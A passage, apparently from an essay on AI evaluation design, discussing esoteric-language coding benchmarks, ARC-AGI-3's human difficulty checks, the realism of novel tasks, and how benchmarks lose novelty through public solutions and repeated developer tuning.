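The esoteric-language study had an ordinary version of every problem, but no language that was equally awkward and widely used, so it couldn't separate the effect of a language's awkwardness from the effect of its rarity. ARC-AGI-3 checks difficulty by having ten people try each game and keeping only games that at least two of them finish. This shows that the games can be finished without special training, though not that most people find them easy.

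### Realism and expiry

No shipping company uses a cargo calendar, so a model that scores poorly on it may still be useful at work. Sharma and colleagues argue that esoteric languages stand in for the private languages and configuration formats that many companies use internally, but those are usually easier to write than Brainfuck. A company's own peculiar scheduling rule is a more realistic target, but the evaluator can't adjust it to separate difficulty from novelty.

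Targets also stop being new over time. Once a rule is public, anyone can write solutions and variations, and later models may train on them. Repeated testing has a similar effect even when the rule stays secret, because developers who adjust a model after each score gradually fit it to that rule.

Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting in November 2026, and sometimes a new language. New problems prevent models from reciting memorized answers, but once models can generate Brainfuck from Python, 40 more Brainfuck problems of the same kind won't make the test structurally new again. To do that, the evaluator has to change the language or the rules and keep some of the changes in reserve.
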